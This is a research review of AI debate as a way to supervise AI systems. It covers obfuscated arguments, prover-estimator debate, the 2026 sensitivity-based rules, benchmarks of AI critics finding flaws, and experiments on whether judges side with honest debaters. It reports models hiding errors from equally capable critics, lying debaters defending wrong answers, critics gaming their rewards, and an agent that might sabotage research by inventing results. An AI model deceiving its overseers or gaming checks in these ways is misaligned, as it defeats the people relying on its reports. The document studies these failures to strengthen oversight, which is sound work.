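The post accepts that a polynomial slowdown can be far too large. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while a justification that people could follow might be about as long as the data itself. A mechanic who recognises a worn bearing by its sound has the same difficulty justifying the judgement. The debaters would then have to start from the model's short argument and expand only the disputed parts, which allows obfuscated arguments again.

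The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice knows what she claims. Suppose Alice says that a huge number has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, and neither debater can check this. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy can't answer, Bob moves the debate to his own number, where he knows the factors, and wins. If the copy can answer, he has to go back to attacking Alice's original argument.

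This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he already knows, and Alice can't tell them from real ones. That isn't always possible. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a required kind of output. The function is designed to be hard to reverse, so Bob can't produce a solved puzzle any more easily than Alice can. If the puzzle allows any output as the target, though, he can pick an input, scramble it and set the result as the target.

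A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, that nobody yet knew how to define "about as hard" usefully, and that a different protocol with better properties was "coming soon".

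## The view that rules can restore it, part two: arguments that survive small errors

The 2023 rules protect Bob from obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, so they can't handle an argument that is too long to write out. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, a game for these longer arguments in which Bob can win without finding the mistake. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler game with stronger guarantees. Both games work only if an honest debater can make an argument for the truth that survives small errors.

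### Winning without finding the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob (the estimator) states how likely each one is to be true. Alice, not Bob, then has to pick a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They then debate that sub-claim in the same way, and in the last round the judge answers the question that remains.

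Bob knows that the earlier 600-digit number isn't prime, but he can't factor it. Alice says that nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. She splits that range into ten parts, each equally likely to contain the smaller of the number's two prime factors, and says that each part contains no divisor. In the 2018 game, Bob would have to guess which part to dispute. Now he can say that exactly one of her ten sub-claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true.

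Alice can't find the factor either. Suppose the judge could check one part immediately, and Alice gained or lost points according to how far off Bob's probability was. If she says Bob's 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, which averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. She can earn points only by knowing more than Bob about where the mistake is, so hiding it from both of them no longer helps her.

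Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can ensure that she wins almost nothing on average by lying. His probabilities don't have to be right, as long as she can't tell which ones are wrong. But the proof only shows that this Bob exists. Each step of his construction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so a developer would have to hope that training produces him. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, and for ten sub-claims that factor alone is about a billion.

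Readers of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the game, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice is a stronger model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend himself against.

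### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 1,000 steps. Bob says the proof is certainly wrong because exactly one step is false, and that any step is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent with each other, and whichever step Alice picks, Bob is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns almost nothing even though she told the truth and he lied.

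Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee that an honest Alice does well to cases where her argument is stable. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρ% chance of coming out wrong, and this limit scales in proportion for larger and smaller errors. For a proof with 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

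If ρ is 4 and Bob lies about the main claim by giving a probability that is off by 80 percentage points, he must be off by at least 20 points on some sub-claim or contradict himself, and Alice earns points for predicting a contradiction. The game also multiplies the stakes by ρ in every round. Bob can make his error four times smaller in the next round, but each percentage point of error then loses him four times as much score, so he gains nothing by dividing a lie into smaller errors.

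The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined the paper, found the mistake and fixed it by using each sub-claim's overall probability.

If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses and the developers don't get an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the game needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because Bob can still beat a lying Alice on average when her argument is unstable.

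Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change many people's minds about the problem. She had always seen the difficulty as making liars lose without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and prover-estimator debate rejects those arguments. She didn't think it solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, expected most people who knew about the problem to see the result as significant progress.

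### Catching a lie with random checks

Li and colleagues connected stability to *fractional block sensitivity* ("sensitivity number" for short), which complexity theorists already used. The sensitivity number equals ρ, and it also gives Bob a simple way to look for errors.

In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice, who defends the agent's work, says that two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counted as support. So if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and the judge checks it, they catch her at least 25% of the time. With ten independent picks, they would catch her about 94% of the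 time, even if Bob knows nothing about the subject.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If she is wrong about one of them, the majority disappears. Bob has only a 2% chance of finding that paper if he checks one of the 50 at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

The sensitivity number makes "too sensitive" precise. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity number is the smallest total that all the weights can have under this condition. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, she would have to be wrong about 17 of them for the majority to disappear. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.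 Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them at least about 26% of the time.

| What Alice says about 99 sub-claims | Errors needed to reverse the conclusion | Sensitivity number | Chance that one check finds an error, if she is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is true, and she names it | 1 | 1 | 100% |
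| Most are true, and in fact all 99 are | 50 | About 2 | At least 51% |
| Most are true, and 66 are | 17 | About 4 | At least 26% |
| Most are true, and 50 are | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| The claim needs all 99, and all 99 are true | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

"Some" claims take the least work to check, because Alice has to name the example, and "every" claims take the most.

### The 2026 rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of rounds, a limit for the sensitivity number, and a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote.

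1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If these answers don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob works out the sensitivity number. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob uses the weights to pick one sub-claim at random. It becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2.
5. After the last round, the judge answers the question that is left. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

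Suppose the judge can't tell whether a paper is correct by looking at it. Alice then has to break the claim that it is correct into 99 smaller claims, and each of those into 99 more. After three levels, checking everything would mean answering 99³, or 970,299, questions. But if the sensitivity number is 4 at every level, a false claim leads Bob to another false claim at least a quarter of the time. Over three rounds, he therefore catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64.

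An honest Alice who knows all the answers wins every debate, so a single loss exposes a liar. It takes about 190 debates to catch a liar 95% of the time. The judge answers one question per debate and Alice answers 297 sub-claims, so she gives about 56,000 answers in total. Under the 2023 rules, the judge would need to check only one question, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 answers.

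Bob needs more debates to catch a lie when the steps are more sensitive or the argument has more levels. If Alice's argument rests on 50 of 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, he may need about 50³, or 125,000, debates. With a sensitivity number of 4 and ten levels, he needs about a million, which is far fewer than the 99¹⁰ questions in a full check but still takes a lot of computing. Developers can set a higher sensitivity limit to allow more fragile arguments, which Li and colleagues describe as a trade-off against the computing needed to check them.

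The theorem also assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If people misjudged the final question 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she was lying. Developers would have to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would. These rates are hard to tell apart if one is about 1% and the other is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

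### Guarantees for every question

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. If developers train the debaters on 10,000 questions and they learn to be honest on 9,900, their average score could be excellent even if all 100 lies are about the questions that matter most. The 2026 rules have a worst-case guarantee that if Alice gives a wrong answer to any question, each debate about it has at least the calculated chance of exposing her.

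Bob also needs to know more about Alice in prover-estimator debate than in the other game. He has a good reply to each fixed strategy of hers, but he may need a new one whenever she changes it. The resulting solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her changes.

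In the newer game, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best way to play whatever the other side does. Alice should give correct answers in a stable argument, and Bob should follow the sampling procedure. The debaters also don't need to be equally able, because Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument. Alice gains nothing by being more capable than he is or by knowing exactly where the flaw is.

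Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are also much easier to train for, but they ran no experiments. Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train small models used the prover-estimator rules, so it doesn't test this argument.

### Why no other rules do much better

Li and colleagues proved that their game is close to the best possible for arguments of this kind. To make the result as strong as they could, they let an honest Bob and the judge work together, look at Alice's entire breakdown and question her freely. They limited only how many of the bottom-level human judgements the two could look up.

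Suppose there are three levels, each with a sensitivity number of 4. However Bob and the judge choose what to look up, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and each look-up adds at most a 1/64 chance of touching that set. If they don't touch it, they can't tell a true conclusion from a false one. To be right at least 90% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, they need at least 52 look-ups. If 50 of 99 sub-claims have to be true at every level, they need 100,000, and if all 99 have to be true, they need about 776,000.

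The new bound doesn't contradict the 2023 result that a judge may need to ask people only one question, because it also counts the judgements that Bob predicts for himself. Under the 2023 rules, he may have to predict all of them. The bound assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different. If 99 sub-claims all reduced to the same question, one look-up would settle them.

The bound applies only if the theory treats people as a black box, as all the earlier theory does. Li and colleagues think methods like Shamir's, which have to look inside a computation, are unlikely to work on people. They leave open whether a milder assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

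The 2018 claim can now be stated more precisely. If the rules force a liar to give a stable argument, refuting the lie takes little work, and nobody needs to know where the lie is. If even the best honest argument is unstable, checking it provably takes a lot of work as long as human judgement remains a black box.

### Which real arguments are stable

Stable arguments combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect much of empirical science and law to work this way. For example, a conclusion might need any two of three pieces of evidence to hold, each of which is 90% likely to be right. If the pieces are independent, the conclusion holds about 97% of the time. If they tend to fail together, this can fall to 85%. An argument that needs all three independent pieces holds 73% of the time, and each further piece it needs lowers that probability.

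Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025, before the correction to the theorem, that they could prove a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. But they didn't know how often people could find such evidence, or whether a judge could tell that it was independent. For example, three studies may look independent but rely on the same faulty survey.

Barnes pointed out that the condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also thinks that debaters can know things for which they have no short, stable argument. Her example is a model that learned to translate without seeing any translations. But she said that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

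Pfau suggested a test case where the debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A liar can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which one a textbook would naturally use. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in this case.

Li and colleagues think little is lost by excluding fragile arguments, because human judgement is imprecise and people should distrust an argument that depends on getting every judgement right. If a reader assesses each paper correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 50 papers in a 50-of-99 majority right is only about 61%.

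Sensitivity to small errors is a good reason to distrust a bare majority of contested studies, but a weaker reason to distrust a mathematical proof. A proof needs every step to be right, though each step can be almost certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and debate only the rest.

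That still leaves claims that are both imprecise and fragile, including some that matter most for safety. "No clause in this contract is unfair" depends on human judgement, and one bad clause makes it false. "This program has no hidden back door" has the same form. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Alice provide so many tests that the program probably works even if some of them prove little. This is a stable argument that the program usually works, but a program with a back door that opens for only one input could pass every test. An honest Alice can point to a back door if there is one, but if there isn't, she may have no stable argument for its absence, and the debate would reject a safe program.

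### The condition in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on this condition. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and asks how the company could argue that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. The sketch has four main claims:

1. Training brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
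2. Debaters who play those strategies give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the company uses the system.
4. The company uses the system only where it can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate, and therefore on stability. According to the sketch, the game returns no answer when an argument isn't stable, so instability doesn't produce false answers, but the method won't be very useful if this happens for a large share of the questions. A company that got no answer to half of its research questions would be tempted to use another method for those, and the safety case wouldn't cover them.

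An average-case guarantee is enough here because the fourth claim restricts the system to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. The sketch also assumes that people usually give the right answers to the final questions. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader described judges who always find cheerful claims likely. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to suit this bias, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big problem and thought better rules could prevent only part of it.

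The sketch stated that nobody could yet make a strong argument for safety in this way. Irving, who co-wrote it, was no more optimistic in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem," and thought that any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems could run into it. The interviewer asked whether this meant that people couldn't rely on the true side having an advantage. Irving answered, "Unless you have some different protocol" that avoids the problem.

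He also said that current models can sustain an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply. Even the three-level example would push that limit. The 2026 rules might be easier for models than a free-form debate, though, because Alice only has to break up one claim per round.

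## How often AI critics find the flaw

The 2026 rules let Bob catch a liar without knowing where the lie is, but under the 2018 and 2023 rules he has to find the false step himself. Under those earlier rules, the search condition therefore depends on how well models find errors in the work of equally capable models. Researchers test this by asking a model, called a *critic*, what is wrong with an answer.

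A critic's detection rate is the share of wrong answers in which it finds the error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers in which it reports an error. Neither means much alone, because a critic that objects to everything has a perfect detection rate.

A critic can also correctly call a proof wrong but blame a sound step. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore gives each critic two scores, one for telling valid proofs from invalid ones and a stricter one for naming the first wrong step. Bob loses a debate if he blames a sound step, so the stricter score better measures a critic's ability to find the flaw.

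### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. Each model learned to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Because the same model did all three tasks, the author and critic were equally capable.

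Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The 2018 claim can only hold as models get stronger if criticism improves in this way, but the flaws in these summaries were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether a model that knows a summary is flawed can also say why. They had the model write two summaries and picked one of them by two methods. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement about flaws. The second used its critiques, and people decided whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the model could explain every flaw it recognised, both methods should have picked equally good summaries. The summaries picked using the yes-or-no judgement were better, by about the same margin for small and large models.

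An honest debater with this gap could recognize that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the false step. The result also has a less worrying explanation. A model may learn that a certain writing style is common in weak summaries, which helps it guess which ones are weak without identifying any particular flaw. Among simpler tasks with checkable answers, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but it was reversed in addition and reading-comprehension questions.

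In one part of the study, writers produced deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted in each. Readers working alone found that flaw 27% of the time, and readers who saw eight critiques from the model found it 45% of the time. The two groups' objections were about equally accurate, with the writers accepting 71% from assisted readers and 73% from the others. Readers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have lowered both detection rates. The experiment didn't measure how often the critic would find the flaw on its own.

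### Bugs in programs

Two years later, another OpenAI team tested critics on code instead of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team then trained a critic on people's ratings of critiques. This critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

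The critic also reported far more imaginary or trivial bugs than the reviewers. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include a real bug. The team could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting was best. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

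Another test used mostly non-code answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers lowered the rating by a similar amount for 6% of such answers. So the critic found serious problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of the problems it reported were false, minor or unconvincing.

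*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and another copy said whether it agreed. The models solved 60–74% of the problems, and as critics they classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly. A critic that approved every solution would be right only about 60–74% of the time, so these critics could tell some flawed solutions from correct ones.

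When the critics were wrong, they usually approved a bad solution and only rarely invented an objection to a good one. This is the opposite of the 2024 pattern. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since these critics were free to agree, while the 2024 procedure made the critic quote passages and comment on them. The scores also reflect only whether the critic approved the solution, so a critic that rejected a faulty program for the wrong reason still got credit.

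### Mathematical proofs

The most detailed figures come from mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 proofs that AI models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts with PhD-level training checked each proof and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The team had first removed proofs that were easy to judge, so the results describe hard cases.

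Several leading models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
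| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The best critics correctly explained the flaw in only a little over half of the invalid proofs. If Bob had GPT-5.5's abilities and had to explain the flaw, about 45% of these invalid proofs would survive a debate even with a perfect judge. Part of the difference between the models is strictness, since those that rejected more invalid proofs also rejected more valid ones.

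In 94 of the 95 false alarms the team classified, GPT-5.5 had been too strict rather than inventing a flaw. For example, it treated a customary omission or an unusual notation as a real error. An honest author could reply that mathematicians always leave out the missing step, but a judge who doesn't know the custom would have to decide whom to believe.

Models that write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on 31 doctoral-level problems. But GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs and still overlooked many in other models' proofs. It also accepted only 53% of the valid proofs on the doctoral-level problems.

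Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert assessments and tested it as a critic on 94 new proofs. In a single run, it rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. When they ran it eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run objected, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. Eight independent runs would have caught practically every invalid proof and rejected about 81% of the valid ones. Instead, the critic mostly found and missed the same errors and raised the same false alarms each time. Repeating a debate therefore helps much less when Bob relies on his own judgement than when the rules make him pick sub-claims at random.

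Checking each step separately seems to help more. *Theoria* (2026) reports a test on 95 proofs from 15 subjects, with one error planted in each proof. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 79 of the errors, and a system that checked every step caught 90. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, where the whole-proof judge caught 20 of 32 and the step-by-step system caught 29.

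*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a similar system that found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid research-level proofs it checked, including one that three ordinary AI judges had repeatedly approved. The system passed eight of eleven valid proofs. One of the other three divided by numbers that the stated definition allowed to be zero. Experts in the field assume these numbers are positive, but the proof didn't include that assumption. The sample is small, and a critic that finds only 75% of flaws would still find all ten about 6% of the time.

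Both systems have to go through the whole proof, so their work grows with its length. They can't help Bob with an argument that is too long to write out.

### Criticising the critic

Training can teach a critic to raise false alarms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade proofs 0, ½ or 1 and rewarded it for matching mathematicians' grades. If a proof deserves 0 because of a gap on line 12, a critic that objects to line 3, which is correct, and grades the proof 0 still gets the full reward. This reward can teach the critic to recognise a bad proof without teaching it to find the flaw.

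Shao and colleagues addressed this with a second model that reads the proof and the criticism and judges whether the alleged problems exist and justify the grade. They trained it on criticisms that mathematicians had rated. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating, so the critic could lose its whole reward for inventing a problem even if its grade was right. The average rating of the critic's work rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. But the second model produced both averages, so some of the improvement may come from the critic learning what that model rates highly.

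Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like". Like debate, it relies on criticism being easier to check than to produce, which Shao and colleagues say they observed. Shao's team stopped using human graders in the last two rounds of training. Several critics examined each proof, several reviewers voted on each criticism, and a proof got a low grade only if enough criticisms won a majority. A proof got full marks if no critic found a genuine problem.

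The model that wrote the proofs also trained against this critic, so it benefited whenever the critic missed an error. To counter this, the team kept retraining the critic on the newest and hardest proofs. Mathematicians then marked the finished model's competition work. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. On the others, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. These results are encouraging for finding flaws, but competition proofs are short and experts know how to grade them.

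A separate critic mattered during training because when Shao and colleagues asked the model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They also had to reward the model for honest self-assessment.

### Mistakes and hidden errors

Most of these tests use unintentional errors, which may be easier or harder to find than lies. A copy of the author may share the misunderstanding that led to the error, and then it will miss the error however hard it looks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), one researcher's account of using AI models for economic theory, calls this the more dangerous failure, since a false lemma that both the author and the critic believe passes unnoticed. A liar, by contrast, knows its answer is wrong, and an equally capable critic has a fair chance of knowing it too.

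Collections of known mistakes also leave out those that nobody has found. McAleese and colleagues noted that the natural bugs in their data were usually easier for people to spot than the inserted ones, since a person had already caught each of them once. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests critics on mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed errors, so a critic could do well and still miss errors that no reader has noticed. The measured false-alarm rate is also only an upper limit, because any complaint that doesn't match a disclosed error counts as false, even if the critic has found a new mistake.

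An author who wants to hide an error can choose which one to make. When one model plays both sides, the author can also test flawed proofs on copies of the critic. If the critic misses 45% of errors and the author tests five flawed proofs, each on a separate copy, at least one would get through about 95% of the time, assuming the five attempts are independent. Critics tend to miss the same errors repeatedly, so that proof would probably get past Bob, the critic in the debate, too.

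Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* and found that a model can hide errors in a proof that an equally capable model misses when asked to list every mistake, especially in research-level mathematics. This is the most direct evidence against the search condition so far, but it covers only proofs. The model put the error into one step of a correct proof, so the theorem could still be true, whereas a lying debater in the 2018 game defends a wrong answer. The critic also couldn't question the author, which Bob can do in a debate with cross-examination. Because the author knew where the error was, the result is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, where neither side knows.

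Under the 2018 claim, Bob can miss some lies, and how many depends on the rewards and penalties. Suppose Alice can't find a valid proof. She can admit this and score nothing, or submit a plausible invalid one, gaining a point if it survives and losing some amount if Bob explains the flaw. If Bob succeeds 55% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did on unintended errors, lying raises Alice's expected score unless the penalty is at least 0.82 points. If Alice hides her errors well enough to bring his success rate down to 30%, the penalty has to be at least 2.3 points. Developers could set it that high, but honest authors would then lose the same number of points whenever a judge believed a false alarm.

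## Whether judges side with the debater who is right

A critic who finds a real flaw still has to convince the judge, and so does an honest author who faces a false criticism. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, in which a judge who already believes a falsehood may accept a bad argument for it. A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, and changes her mind when a debater points out her bias. A weak judge accepts misleading evidence that supports what she already believes, and the debaters then learn in training to supply more of it.

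If this is right, debate helps judges above a certain threshold of ability and harms those below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. The threshold might differ from one question to the next, and they didn't know which side of it people are on.

Majority voting has the same kind of threshold. If nine judges vote independently, the majority is right 73% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

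Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people debate questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. They warned that the debaters have to be skilled. Among beginners, honesty might win only because the liars haven't yet learned to lie well.

### What the experiments measure

In most of the experiments, two debaters defend opposite answers, one of which is correct, and the judge picks an answer. If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures accuracy this way, with two identical copies of a debater. A result of 50% means lying works as well as telling the truth.

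Researchers often report instead how much better judges do under debate than under consultancy. In the usual form of consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person who asks one AI model for an answer is in much the same position as the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* uses consultancy to represent a worst case of training a model on people's ratings, which can reward it for merely sounding truthful.

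A gain over consultancy can be large even if the liar often wins. Suppose a judge believes consultants 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. That rate is realistic, since an AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about that often, according to the researcher Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If half the consultants are wrong, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the honest side wins 60% of debates, debate has improved accuracy by ten points, but the liar still wins 40% of the time. The gain can also be zero when the honest side usually wins, if the judge is right 90% of the time with or without an opponent.

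How often a judge sides with the honest debater also depends on how accurate the judge is without help. A judge who already knows 85% of the answers will side with the honest debater in most debates, however bad the arguments are.

A debater's win rate against other debaters measures its persuasiveness, averaged over the right and wrong answers it defends. A debater can raise its win rate by becoming a better liar, so a high win rate isn't evidence that honesty has an advantage.

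### Early debates about texts

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write debates of one or two turns for human judges. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer debates and stronger debaters. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knew were genuine. After each round, the judge could stop or accept a small penalty to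 continue.

The honest side won 84% of these debates, and judges were right in 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. The researchers attributed 46% of the judges' errors in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. If better debaters avoided these errors and nothing else changed, the honest side would win about 91% of the time. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which more skilled consultants would presumably do more often.

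When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't prompted it well enough. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and weaker models or people as judges, again with a text that only the debaters could see. They made debaters more persuasive by, for example, generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model liked best. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and the strongest debaters gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. In consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges became less accurate with stronger consultants because they agreed with them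 more often.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. They also trained a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right, so that it wouldn't believe every consultant. Debate was the only method they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debater grew stronger.

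These experiments are the best evidence that the honest side's margin grows with skill, but they favour honesty in two ways. First, the debaters could quote a text that neither of them could fake, so an honest debater could sometimes win just by finding the right sentence. Few disputes about a research plan or a forecast have such a text. Second, the stories in the 2023 experiment were fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, so judges rarely had a prior opinion that could cause belief bias.

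### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave smaller gains over consultancy and didn't consistently do better than a judge answering alone.

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported why debate might help some judges and not others. In its tests on code and logic puzzles, a model defended its own solution over two rounds while a copy of the same model acted as critic. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything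 scores badly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
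| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what the debaters said. The gain came mainly from judges approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more of the right ones.

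In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to take the critic's opinion as evidence and summarise it.

The researchers had only five pairs, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their result also doesn't measure how often an honest debater wins, because the critic was free to agree and nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The experiment shows that judges can use an honest objection, but not that they can resist a dishonest one. A judge who summarises objections without checking them might summarise a false one just as readily.

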